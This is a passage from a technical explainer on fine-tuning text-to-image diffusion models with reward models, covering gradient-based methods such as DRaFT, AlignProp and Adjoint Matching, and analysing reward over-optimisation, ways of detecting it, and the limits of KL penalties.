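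‖ε − ε_θ(y_t)‖² − ‖ε_old(x_t) − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

Here y_t is a demonstration with noise ε added, x_t is a noisy image generated by a frozen copy of the current model, and ε_old is that copy's prediction. The left-hand term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and the right-hand term pushes the model away from its current behaviour. The loss has no logistic function, so its derivation does not need Jensen's inequality, although it still uses forward noising for the demonstrations. Training skips an example once its margin passes a small threshold.

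In the published settings, the frozen copy is updated after every training step, so the two networks are identical when the next gradient is computed. The right-hand term is then at its minimum of zero and has no gradient. If the code follows the published algorithm, the generated samples affect only whether an example is skipped, and the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a stopping rule.

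The Diffusion-DRO loss contains no reward model, but Wu and colleagues used one, HPSv2, to select the demonstrations. They chose 500 high-scoring images from the Pick-a-Pic training set. On Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Diffusion-DRO had the higher PickScore in 71.2% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning on the same 500 images, and in 64.0% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO starting from that fine-tuned model.

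They also ran a human study with 60 prompts for each comparison and 35 responses per prompt, taking the majority choice for each prompt. Raters preferred Diffusion-DRO to the original Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 75% of prompts, to Diffusion-KTO on 66.7%, and to Diffusion-DPO on 56.7%. Diffusion-KTO learns from images labelled individually as good or bad, and both it and Diffusion-DPO started from the fine-tuned model. The Diffusion-DPO result is 34 prompts out of 60. If the two methods were equally good, Diffusion-DRO would do at least this well about 18% of the time.

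## How do methods that use the gradient of the reward work?

DDPO and the other policy-gradient methods use only the score that a reward model returns. But most reward models are neural networks, so we can also compute the gradient of the score, ∇r(x_0), which is the direction that raises the score fastest for a small change to the image. Because the reward is roughly linear near a given image, a small step along the gradient changes it about √N times as much as a step of the same length in a random direction, where N is the number of values in the image (√N is 128 for Stable Diffusion v1.4). Policy-gradient methods have to estimate this direction by averaging over random noise, whereas one backward pass through the reward model computes it exactly.

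### Differentiating through the sampling chain

Once we fix the starting noise and any noise added later, the finished image is an ordinary differentiable function of the weights. The chain rule gives

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)ᵀ (∂x_0/∂x_{t−1})ᵀ ∇r(x_0)

The first factor is the direct effect of the weights on one denoising step, with x_t held fixed. The second carries that effect through all the later steps, so it is a product of Jacobians (matrices of derivatives), one for each of those steps. Two groups published methods based on this formula within weeks of each other. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduced AlignProp in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*.

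Memory is the obvious obstacle, because backpropagation needs the network's internal activations from every denoising step. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB, so Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that 50 chained steps would take about 1 TB. Training only small added matrices (LoRA), with 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million, halves this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few values and recomputes the rest when needed, then cuts it to 15 GB but roughly doubles the computation per training step.

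#### How many steps to differentiate

Memory turned out not to be the only problem. If each Jacobian stretched the gradient by 10%, 50 of them would multiply it by 117. Clark and colleagues found that gradients do explode as they pass through more steps, and *You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports the same for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Clipping large gradients helped but did not close the gap, so DRaFT-K differentiates only the last K steps and treats the image before them as fixed. These are the HPSv2 scores after tuning Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPSv2:

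| Steps differentiated | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, with extra noise samples (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |

DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again in one step and sums the resulting gradients. With two such repeats, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for around 10% more computation.

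Training the last step alone can work, even though the layout of the picture is settled long before, because the same weights are used at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched on the tuned weights only near the end of sampling, the images changed little unless at least the last 10 to 20 steps used them.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published alongside ImageReward, is older than both methods. It stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the clean image directly from there, and backpropagates the reward gradient through that one prediction. Xu and colleagues chose steps 30 to 40 out of 40 because ImageReward's scores did not reliably separate good images from bad ones in predictions from earlier steps.

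The three groups disagree about how many sampling steps to backpropagate through. Xu and colleagues found that training on the last step alone was unstable and gave bad results, yet DRaFT-1 trains only on that step and scored slightly above ReFL. AlignProp draws the number of differentiated steps at random between 0 and 50. On HPSv2, this scored 0.330, against 0.314 for a fixed 10 steps and 0.291 for one, the reverse of DRaFT's ordering. The setups differ in prompts, training length and other settings, and no experiment isolates the cause. Random truncation also biases the gradient, because it nearly always includes the last step and almost never the first. On average, AlignProp therefore uses the full gradient with weights that fall steadily towards the start of sampling.

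### Fast learning and fast exploitation

Using the reward gradient makes fine-tuning much faster. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They used corrected DDPO results because the original aesthetic-reward code had a bug. On identical hardware, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The higher scores also corresponded to a visible improvement. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' human study, with 500 responses per question, raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to DDPO's 82% of the time and to ReFL's 71% of the time.

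The same precision makes it easy for tuning to exploit flaws in the reward model, because the gradient includes directions in which the score rises although the picture gets no better. Attackers use the same calculation to build adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier. Clark and colleagues demonstrated the connection by tuning Stable Diffusion so that a classifier labelled its pictures of mice as cats. The animals kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures.

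With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRaFT first improved the images and then collapsed, producing nearly identical ones. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through the whole sampling chain, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Neither objective penalises moving away from the reference model, and ReFL does so only indirectly, through the ordinary pre-training loss on real images. A policy-gradient method can exploit the same flaws in the reward but takes longer to do so, so comparing methods after equal training time exaggerates the difference. Comparing models that have reached the same reward is fairer.

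These methods also need a reward with a useful gradient. Clark and colleagues had to rewrite JPEG compression in differentiable form, and they used an object detector's confidence scores instead of a count of objects.

### Tuning as a control problem

To aim for the tilted distribution instead of the highest reward, a gradient method has to include the KL penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues do this by describing tuning in continuous time. They take the stochastic sampler of the reference model and add a correction u to its drift, the non-random part of its motion:

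x_{t−Δ} = x_t + Δ h_ref(x_t, t) + Δ g_t u(x_t, t) + g_t √Δ ε

Here h_ref is the reference drift, g_t is the noise strength and t runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image). The correction moves the mean of a step by Δ g_t u, and the step's standard deviation is g_t √Δ. The formula for two Gaussians therefore gives a KL divergence of

‖Δ g_t u‖² / (2 g_t² Δ) = (Δ/2) ‖u‖²

Adding up the steps and letting them shrink turns the path KL into an expected squared size:

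path KL = E[∫ ½ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt]

Training should then maximise E[r(x_0)] minus β times this integral. Engineers know this as a stochastic control problem, in which u is the control. Its solution is the continuous-time version of the earlier formula for the optimal step:

u*(x_t, t) = (g_t / β) ∇V_t(x_t)

The best correction follows the gradient of the soft value V_t. It is larger where the sampler adds more noise, because a given shift in the mean then incurs a smaller KL penalty. Computing ∇V_t is the hard part, and the formula doesn't give a method for it.

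### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues estimate this gradient by carrying the reward gradient backwards along each sampled trajectory. Their algorithm, Adjoint Matching, uses the memoryless noise schedule, for which h_ref = −2v_ref − x_t/(1 − t). It repeats three operations:

1. Simulate trajectories with the current tuned model and store every x_t.
2. Set z_0 = ∇r(x_0) and solve backwards, from the finished image towards the noise: z_{t+Δ} = z_t + Δ (∂h_ref/∂x_t)ᵀ z_t.
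3. Change the weights to reduce Σ_t ‖u_θ(x_t, t) − (g_t/β) z_t‖², where u_θ = 2(v_ref − v_θ)/g_t.

The vector z_t, the "lean adjoint", measures how a small change to x_t would affect the final reward if the reference drift carried that change forward. The regression treats x_t and z_t as constants, so the gradient for the weights never passes between steps, and each step needs only the memory for a single network evaluation. z_t is computed backward in time, and each step of that computation takes one backward pass through the frozen reference network.

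The full adjoint also includes the nudge's effect on later corrections and their penalties. Adjoint Matching drops these terms because they average to zero at the optimum. The update is then no longer the gradient of the original objective, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is still the only point where the expected loss has zero gradient. The proof assumes that u can be any function, so a real network could still converge to a different solution.

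The familiar Gaussian example shows the algorithm at work. Let the reference produce N(0, 1), with r(x) = x and β = 1. The reward gradient at the finished sample is 1, and solving backwards gives

z_t = (1 − t) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

This equals ∇V_t on every trajectory because the model is linear. At t = 0.9, near pure noise, z_t is only 0.12, since a change to x_t there has little effect on the result. The regression target changes the velocity by t/((1 − t)² + t²), which turns the reference into the flow model for the tilted distribution, N(1, 1). For images, z_t differs between trajectories, and the regression averages over them.

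#### How it compares

The main experiment tuned a text-to-image flow model on ImageReward, with 40,000 prompts per run and roughly the same training time for each method. The results below are averages over three runs on 1,000 test prompts, with deterministic sampling. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt.

| Method | CLIP score | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
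| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 (all steps) | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Full adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.0004 | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

HPSv2 was not part of the training reward. At the same HPSv2 score, Adjoint Matching kept far more diversity than DRaFT-1. Its lead in diversity over DRaFT-40 was much smaller (39.9 against 36.5, with standard errors of about 1.6), but it also matched prompts better. DRaFT-40 did much worse with the stochastic sampler, scoring 20.0 on HPSv2.

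The full adjoint had the same objective but changed the model less in the time available, so its higher diversity does not show a better trade-off. The comparison does support the claim that dropping the extra terms speeds up learning. None of these measurements tests whether the tuned models reached the tilted distribution. At β = 0.001, that distribution would multiply an image's probability relative to one that scored 0.01 lower by about 22,000, compared with the original model.

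Solving backwards through a large network is slow, so Guo and colleagues switch to a deterministic sampler and train on only the last few steps. On FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter model, this truncation cut the time for an update from 345 seconds to 32. They also replace the squared size of u with higher powers, which penalises the largest corrections more heavily and spreads the change over more steps. In their tests on SiT-XL/2, with HPSv2 as the training reward, stochastic Adjoint Matching on the last ten steps raised the average ImageReward score from −0.66 to 0.49, compared with 0.27 for DRaFT-1 and 0.28 for ReFL.

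### Soft Q-based Diffusion Finetuning

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* builds a cheaper KL-regularised method, SQDF, on the earlier shortcut of scoring a guess at the finished image. It takes a noisy image x_t from storage, runs one step of the tuned model to get x_{t−1}, predicts a clean image x̂_0 from that, and minimises

−γ^{t−1} r(x̂_0(x_{t−1})) + β D_t(x_t)

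where D_t is the KL divergence of the step. Writing x_{t−1} as μ_θ + σ_t ε lets the reward gradient flow into the weights through that one step, so there is no chain of sampling steps to differentiate.

Three additions make the shortcut usable. First, the guess comes from a consistency model, because the usual one-jump formula is very inaccurate for noisy images. A consistency model is a network trained to jump from any noise level to the end of the deterministic trajectory. Second, a buffer of past samples keeps rare, high-reward images in training. Third, the discount γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of the reward at early steps, where the guesses are worst. With γ = 0.95, the reward at the first of 50 steps would count for 8% of its full weight, which is like multiplying β by 12 at that step. The tilted distribution is therefore no longer the optimum of the discounted objective.

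The experiments tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic score or HPSv2 and tracked other scores as the reward rose. With the aesthetic reward, DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but prompt matching and diversity fell sharply. DDPO did not reach comparable scores and also lost diversity quickly. At the same reward, SQDF preserved prompt matching and diversity better than these methods. Adding a KL penalty to DDPO and DRaFT, with several values of β, generally did not make them match SQDF.

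A second test limited the number of times each method could query the aesthetic predictor, to simulate a reward that is expensive to measure. The gradient methods trained a substitute reward model on the predictor's scores. SEIKO, an earlier method, differentiates through the sampling chain and uses a KL penalty.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
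| SEIKO | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF reached almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts. In ablations, SQDF without the discount eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but prompt matching and diversity dropped significantly. Removing the buffer only reduced diversity from 0.58 to 0.56. Much of SQDF's benefit may come from the discount keeping the early steps, and with them the layout, close to the original model. This suits an aesthetic reward, which can rise through changes of style, better than a reward for placing objects correctly.

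### Two ways to estimate the same gradient

All these methods need ∇V_t, and so do the policy-gradient methods, although their formulas never mention it. *Reward Score Matching*, published in April 2026, shows that many of them amount to fitting the tuned score to one target,

reference score + ∇V_t(x_t) / β

with different weights on the noise levels and different limits on the size of an update. The main difference is how they estimate the second term. First-order methods, such as SQDF, differentiate the reward. Zeroth-order methods, including DDPO and GRPO, only evaluate it.

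The link between them is Stein's identity. For a smooth function F and Gaussian noise ε,

E[F(μ + σε) ε] / σ = E[∇F(μ + σε)]

The left-hand side multiplies values of F by the noise that produced them, as REINFORCE does with the reward, while the right-hand side averages gradients of F. Sample estimates of the two sides have the same mean but different variances. If F is linear in N dimensions, each sampled gradient is exact, but the left-hand side needs about N samples, even after centring F, to reduce its squared error to the squared length of the gradient. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, that is about 16,000 samples. Real training needs far fewer per image because the weights are shared and errors average out across prompts and steps.

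First-order methods have low noise but are biased, because they usually differentiate the reward of a guessed image. Differentiating through the whole chain would remove that bias but bring back the exploding gradients. Zeroth-order methods avoid the bias by computing the reward on finished images, although most still estimate the gradient of the expected reward and not of the soft value.

Estimates based on guesses are worst at early steps, when the image is mostly noise, while those based on reward evaluations are least informative at late steps, when each step has little influence on the reward. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, *Reward Score Matching* found that a biased estimate could beat an unbiased one when computation was limited.

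A count of objects or a text-recognition score has no useful gradient, so it requires either a zeroth-order method or a trained differentiable substitute. First-order methods are usually much faster for style and texture, which late steps control, but composition is harder for them. In *Reward Score Matching*, the performance of existing first-order methods dropped sharply when they were trained on HPSv2.1 with prompts that specify objects and positions, because they give early steps so little weight. Restoring that weight and using the reward gradient at the real finished image made them learn substantially faster.

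Zeroth-order methods can also benefit from drawing more samples at early steps when the reward depends on composition. On the GenEval object checks, this reached a score of 0.97 about five times faster than an existing variant of GRPO, though the comparison used the baseline's published curve rather than a new run.

The choice of estimator does not change the reward. If a reward model scores saturated colours too highly, both kinds of method reward the diffusion model for producing them. The redesigned methods in *Reward Score Matching* did not eliminate reward hacking.

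## What goes wrong when tuning continues for too long?

Tuning raises the proxy reward, a score the developer chose to stand in for the true reward, which is what the developer wants. The two usually rise together at first. Over-optimisation begins when further increases in the proxy reward lower the true reward.

### When is a proxy reward hackable?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with the model that tuning started from. Let r̃ be the proxy reward and r the true reward. For finished images, their definition has two parts:

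- r̃ is a proxy for r if the two have a positive correlation over the reference model's images.
- The proxy is hackable if some model p that maximises the average of r̃ has a lower average true reward than the reference model:

E_{x_0 ~ p}[r(x_0)] < E_{x_0 ~ p_ref}[r(x_0)]

The correlation condition rules out proxies that were never sensible, such as r̃ = −r, which also lowers the true reward when maximised. The reference model serves as the threshold because a developer whose tuned model falls below it would have done better not to tune. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same threshold to diffusion models but leaves out the correlation condition.

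In a traffic simulator example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps of a motorway. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stood still. Average speed had looked like a good proxy because it goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally. Drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

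### A worked example

Suppose that x measures how vivid an image's colours are, and that x follows N(0, 1) over the reference model's samples. The proxy reward is r̃(x) = x. The true reward is r(x) = x − x²/4, which rises with vividness up to x = 2 and then falls. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.94 over these samples.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum for this proxy is N(m, 1) with m = 1/β, as shown earlier. Its average true reward is m − (m² + 1)/4.

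| m | KL from reference | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Correlation over the tuned model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −0.25 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | −1.50 | −0.97 |

Over-optimisation starts at m = 2, where the model's quality peaks, but quality does not fall below the reference model's until m passes 4. Among the tuned model's images, the correlation between proxy score and quality reaches zero exactly at the peak and then turns negative, so the highest-scoring images become the worst ones. A developer who checked the proxy only on the reference model's images would not have detected this problem.

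No model maximises this proxy, because m can grow without bound. If the tuned model can only reach means up to some limit, the proxy is hackable whenever that limit is above 4.

### Three kinds of failure

#### Exploiting a flaw in the reward

Sometimes the reward model gives a high score to an image that fails at what the reward is supposed to measure. Black and colleagues found this when they used DDPO, with a reward based on LLaVA's descriptions, to teach Stable Diffusion to draw a given number of animals. The model learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA misread the lettering as the number of animals shown. Other researchers had already exploited this weakness in image classifiers and called it a "typographic attack".

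Preference models have subtler flaws. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image generator on several rewards separately. Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then over-saturated, unrealistic pictures. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, so the study is evidence about the rewards more than about denoising. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, describe a similar pattern in diffusion models, where training on preference rewards often leads to a few recurring styles, colours and visual templates.

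#### Losing quality that the reward does not measure

A reward can also be accurate and still leave out most of what makes a good picture. When Black and colleagues kept rewarding large files, the pictures eventually lost all recognisable content and turned into noise. The files were in fact large, but the reward didn't depend on whether the pictures showed anything.

Text and object rewards have the same weakness. He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of them with GRPO and no KL penalty:

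| Score | Original model | Tuned for text, 600 steps | Tuned for object checks, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | **0.93** | 0.60 |
| GenEval (object checks) | 0.63 | 0.52 | **0.95** |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| CLIP similarity to prompt | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
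| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

Bold marks the reward used in training. Tuning for text lowered every other score, and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Liang and colleagues found that models trained on GenEval alone drew the requested objects correctly but often left out the background. They add that this can happen very early in training, so even a short run may be too long. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that tuning FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and two related methods on GenEval2, a newer set of compositional prompts, visibly degrades image quality.

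*Flow-OPD* (2026) explains such losses of ability with a first-order approximation. A small change Δθ in the weights changes any other ability by roughly the gradient of that ability multiplied by Δθ. Training updates the weights to raise the reward, so this product can be negative for an ability that the reward leaves out.

Almost all rewards fail to penalise certain defects. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head appeared whichever reward they used. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a defect, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor in 42%, both close to chance. ImageReward did better, at 68% with ties counted as half. Grounding DINO, an object detector,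 gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

#### Losing variety

Variety can disappear even if the reward is perfect. Suppose people rate one composition at 0.81 and another at 0.80, and the reward model reproduces those ratings exactly. With β = 0.002, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of the first composition over the second by e⁵, about 148. The second composition almost disappears, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in quality. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that if a single image has the highest reward, the optimal distribution concentrates on that image as β approaches zero.

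They also describe how training reinforces the loss of diversity. As soon as the model shifts towards one kind of image, it samples that kind more often and learns mostly from it. Once it no longer samples the alternatives, they produce no gradient, so the KL penalty can't bring them back.

When Liu and colleagues tuned with Flow-GRPO on PickScore without the KL penalty, visual diversity collapsed but image quality did not fall. They call this a form of reward hacking. It does not fit Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the true reward scores each image separately, because a model that always makes the same excellent image would still have a high average reward. The loss of diversity counts as a failure only if the true goal includes a property of the whole set of images.

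A model can also exploit a gap in the reward and lose variety at the same time. Deng and colleagues used DDPO to tune a model on the aesthetic predictor, which does not receive the prompt. The model came to ignore its prompts completely and made similar images for all of them.

### How do researchers detect over-optimisation?

#### Held-out rewards

The usual test is to score the tuned model with rewards that were not used in training. Liu and colleagues, for example, used the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, an image-quality model called DeQA and a general-purpose scorer called UnifiedReward. They computed these scores on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, so that the test also covered abilities outside the training task.

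Whether a model appears over-optimised depends on which scores the tester picks. In He and colleagues' object-trained model, CLIP similarity to the prompt rose slightly while HPSv3 fell by about three points. Tuning would therefore count as an improvement if the tester treated CLIP similarity as the true reward, but as reward hacking if they used HPSv3.

A drop in several scores at once is stronger evidence, but steady scores are less reassuring than they look because reward models miss some of the same flaws. DeQA chose the clean image in only 51% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. PickScore, the aesthetic predictor and early versions of HPS all build on CLIP, so an image that one of them scores too highly may well score too highly on the others.

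Ratings from a large vision-language model are not conclusive either. In one test by Hong and colleagues, GPT-4o rated realism from 0 to 1. Training on HPS raised the rating from 0.36 to 0.45 for the small version of Janus-Pro and lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 for the large one, even though both versions produced the same kinds of defect.

In a comparison of methods, one can also look safe merely because it has learned less. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models that have reached the same aesthetic score, using 12 other measures of preference, fidelity, diversity and richness. Matching the training reward makes the comparison fairer, although with 12 measures some differences will arise by chance.

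#### Diversity scores

Scores for single images cannot reveal a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about language models: after a collapse, each output still gets a high mark, and the damage shows only when someone compares many outputs. For images, He and colleagues generate a group for one prompt, convert each image into a vector with the vision network DINOv3, and average the distances between all pairs:

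diversity = mean over i ≠ j of (1 − cosine similarity of images i and j)

This average can stay high even when images repeat. Suppose a group of 24 images contains only two different pictures, 0.4 apart, each repeated 12 times. Of the 276 pairs, 144 combine the two pictures, so the average distance is 0.21. The table in He and colleagues' paper appears to multiply distances by 100, which would make this 21, close to the original model's 21.84. The distance from each image to its nearest neighbour would reveal the repetition, because it would be zero.

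A high diversity score is not always good, because broken images and images that ignore the prompt also differ from one another. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* instead plots the region that a model's images occupy in the feature space of another network, DreamSim, and finds that this region shrinks steadily during GRPO training. The plot makes the collapse easier to see but does not separate useful variety from errors.

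#### Distance from the reference model

A developer can track the KL divergence from the reference model throughout training without judging quality, but it measures how much the model has changed, not whether the change is harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a model can move far from the reference in ways unrelated to the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. In diffusion models, the path KL also depends on the sampler's noise, as shown earlier, so equal values from two experiments may not be comparable.

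The tuned model's distance from the original needs to be measured even when the penalty weight is known. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the same weight gives widely different results on different architectures.

Clipping compares each model only with the one that generated the latest batch, so it does not limit how far the model moves in total. Ping and colleagues show that it also works unevenly. The log of the density ratio averages −D over the old model's samples, where D is the KL divergence between the old and new versions of a step, so most ratios are below 1. Steps from good images therefore reach the upper limit too rarely, and steps from bad images reach the lower limit too often. As a result, clipping is weakest where training reinforces what the proxy rewards.

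#### Human judgement

Human ratings come closest to the true reward. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as a rise in reward scores while people judge the images to be worse. But ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and people often disagree. If raters prefer one model 52% of the time, a study needs about 2,400 independent comparisons for the usual 95% margin of error to exclude a tie. Detecting a peak in human preference would require a study of that size at many points in training.

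People who compare two images at a time also can't tell that the model makes the same picture for everyone. The choice of checkpoint affects what they see, too. For the example images in their paper, Black and colleagues looked through each run and picked the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can do, but it hides the harm that further training would have done.

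### The curves from language models

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised language models against the proxies. They could measure the true reward at every stage by running the gold model.

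They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

- **Best-of-n:** d (k₁ − k₂ d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d (k₁ − k₂ log d)

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The worked example above follows the best-of-n formula exactly, because its KL is m²/2, which gives m = √2 d, and the gain over the reference model is m − m²/4 = d(√2 − d/2).

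For best-of-n, the entire gain has disappeared once the KL is four times its value at the peak, as in the example, where the KL goes from 2 to 8. For reinforcement learning, the second formula implies that this happens at e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak's KL, so the decline takes longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

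Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors grow in the region that optimisation reaches, like the x²/4 in the worked example. Random errors alone do not cause this fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the true reward keeps rising, by half of every gain on the proxy.

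Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their model, possible answers have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

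σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Ten times as much data therefore raises the KL budget by only about 2.3 units. Optimising beyond that budget brings no further gain and may do harm. A law of this form fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, with R² between 97% and 99%.

Over-optimisation also occurs when training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to language models tuned directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall in true reward more than the exact formula. Fu and colleagues saw oversaturated images after long Diffusion-DPO training, which suggests that image models behave similarly.

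### Are there similar curves for diffusion models?

Most of the evidence on over-optimisation in diffusion models comes from held-out scores at a few points in training. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train one model on four prompts, with ImageReward as the reward and the aesthetic score as the held-out measure. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations. They describe the over-optimisation as significant but not severe, and the images at 20,000 evaluations still looked good.

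In a longer text-rendering run, He and colleagues used their own selective KL penalty. The HPSv3 score rose from 9.70 to 9.75 in the first 600 steps, then fell to 9.51 by step 1,400, while text accuracy kept rising, from 0.92 to 0.96. These changes are small, and three measurements are too few to locate the peak.

When the training reward itself falls, as it did at the end of Sheng and colleagues' long run, the problem is different because training is no longer optimising the proxy.

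None of these experiments fits a formula relating true reward to KL. This would be harder for a diffusion model than for a language model, because the marginal KL is intractable and the path KL changes with the sampler. True reward could therefore peak at a different KL even if the images were identical. The gold-model method would still work, since it only needs a large image reward model to define the true reward and smaller ones to act as proxies.

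## Does a KL penalty prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty is the usual defence against over-optimisation, and most published comparisons find that it helps. But it only limits how far the tuned model moves from the reference model and doesn't correct the proxy reward. How well it works therefore depends on the penalty's weight β and on whether the reference model rarely generates the images that the proxy overrates.

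### Why the penalty should help

Many exploits are images that the reference model hardly ever makes. Suppose a good image has a proxy reward of 0.8 and an exploit has 0.9, but the reference model makes the exploit 1,000 times less often. In the tilted distribution, the odds of the exploit against the good image are exp(0.1/β)/1000. With β = 0.02, the tuned model makes about one exploit for every seven good images. With β = 0.01, it makes about 22 exploits for every good image.

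The penalty also limits how bad the result can be. As before, r̃ is the proxy reward and r is the true reward. Let B be the difference between the largest and smallest values of the error r̃ − r. The optimum p* can't do worse than the reference model on the penalised objective, so its gain in proxy reward is at least β times its KL divergence from the reference. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, the average error can grow by at most B√(KL/2). Combining the two gives

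E_{p*}[r] − E_{p_ref}[r] ≥ β KL − B √(KL/2) ≥ −B² / (8β)

With B = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the true reward can fall by at most 0.05. With β = 0.001 the limit is 5, which gives no protection for a reward between 0 and 1. The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the optimum.

### What no value of β can fix

He and colleagues point out that if the reference model makes two images equally often, tilting makes the tuned model favour the one with the higher proxy reward, even if it is the worse picture. If the worse picture's proxy reward is 0.1 higher, the tuned model makes it 2.7 times as often as the better one at β = 0.1 and 1.1 times as often at β = 1. Increasing β weakens this preference, but no finite β removes it.

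In the earlier example of vivid colours, the true reward is highest at β = 0.5, and any β below 0.25 makes the tuned model worse than the reference. The average proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so it can't be used to find the best β.

The penalty also suppresses good images. If two images have equal rewards but the reference model rarely makes one of them, the tuned model will rarely make it either. He and colleagues measured a related drawback by tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects. They trained the model on one to nine objects and also tested it on ten and eleven.

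| Model after 2,000 steps | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
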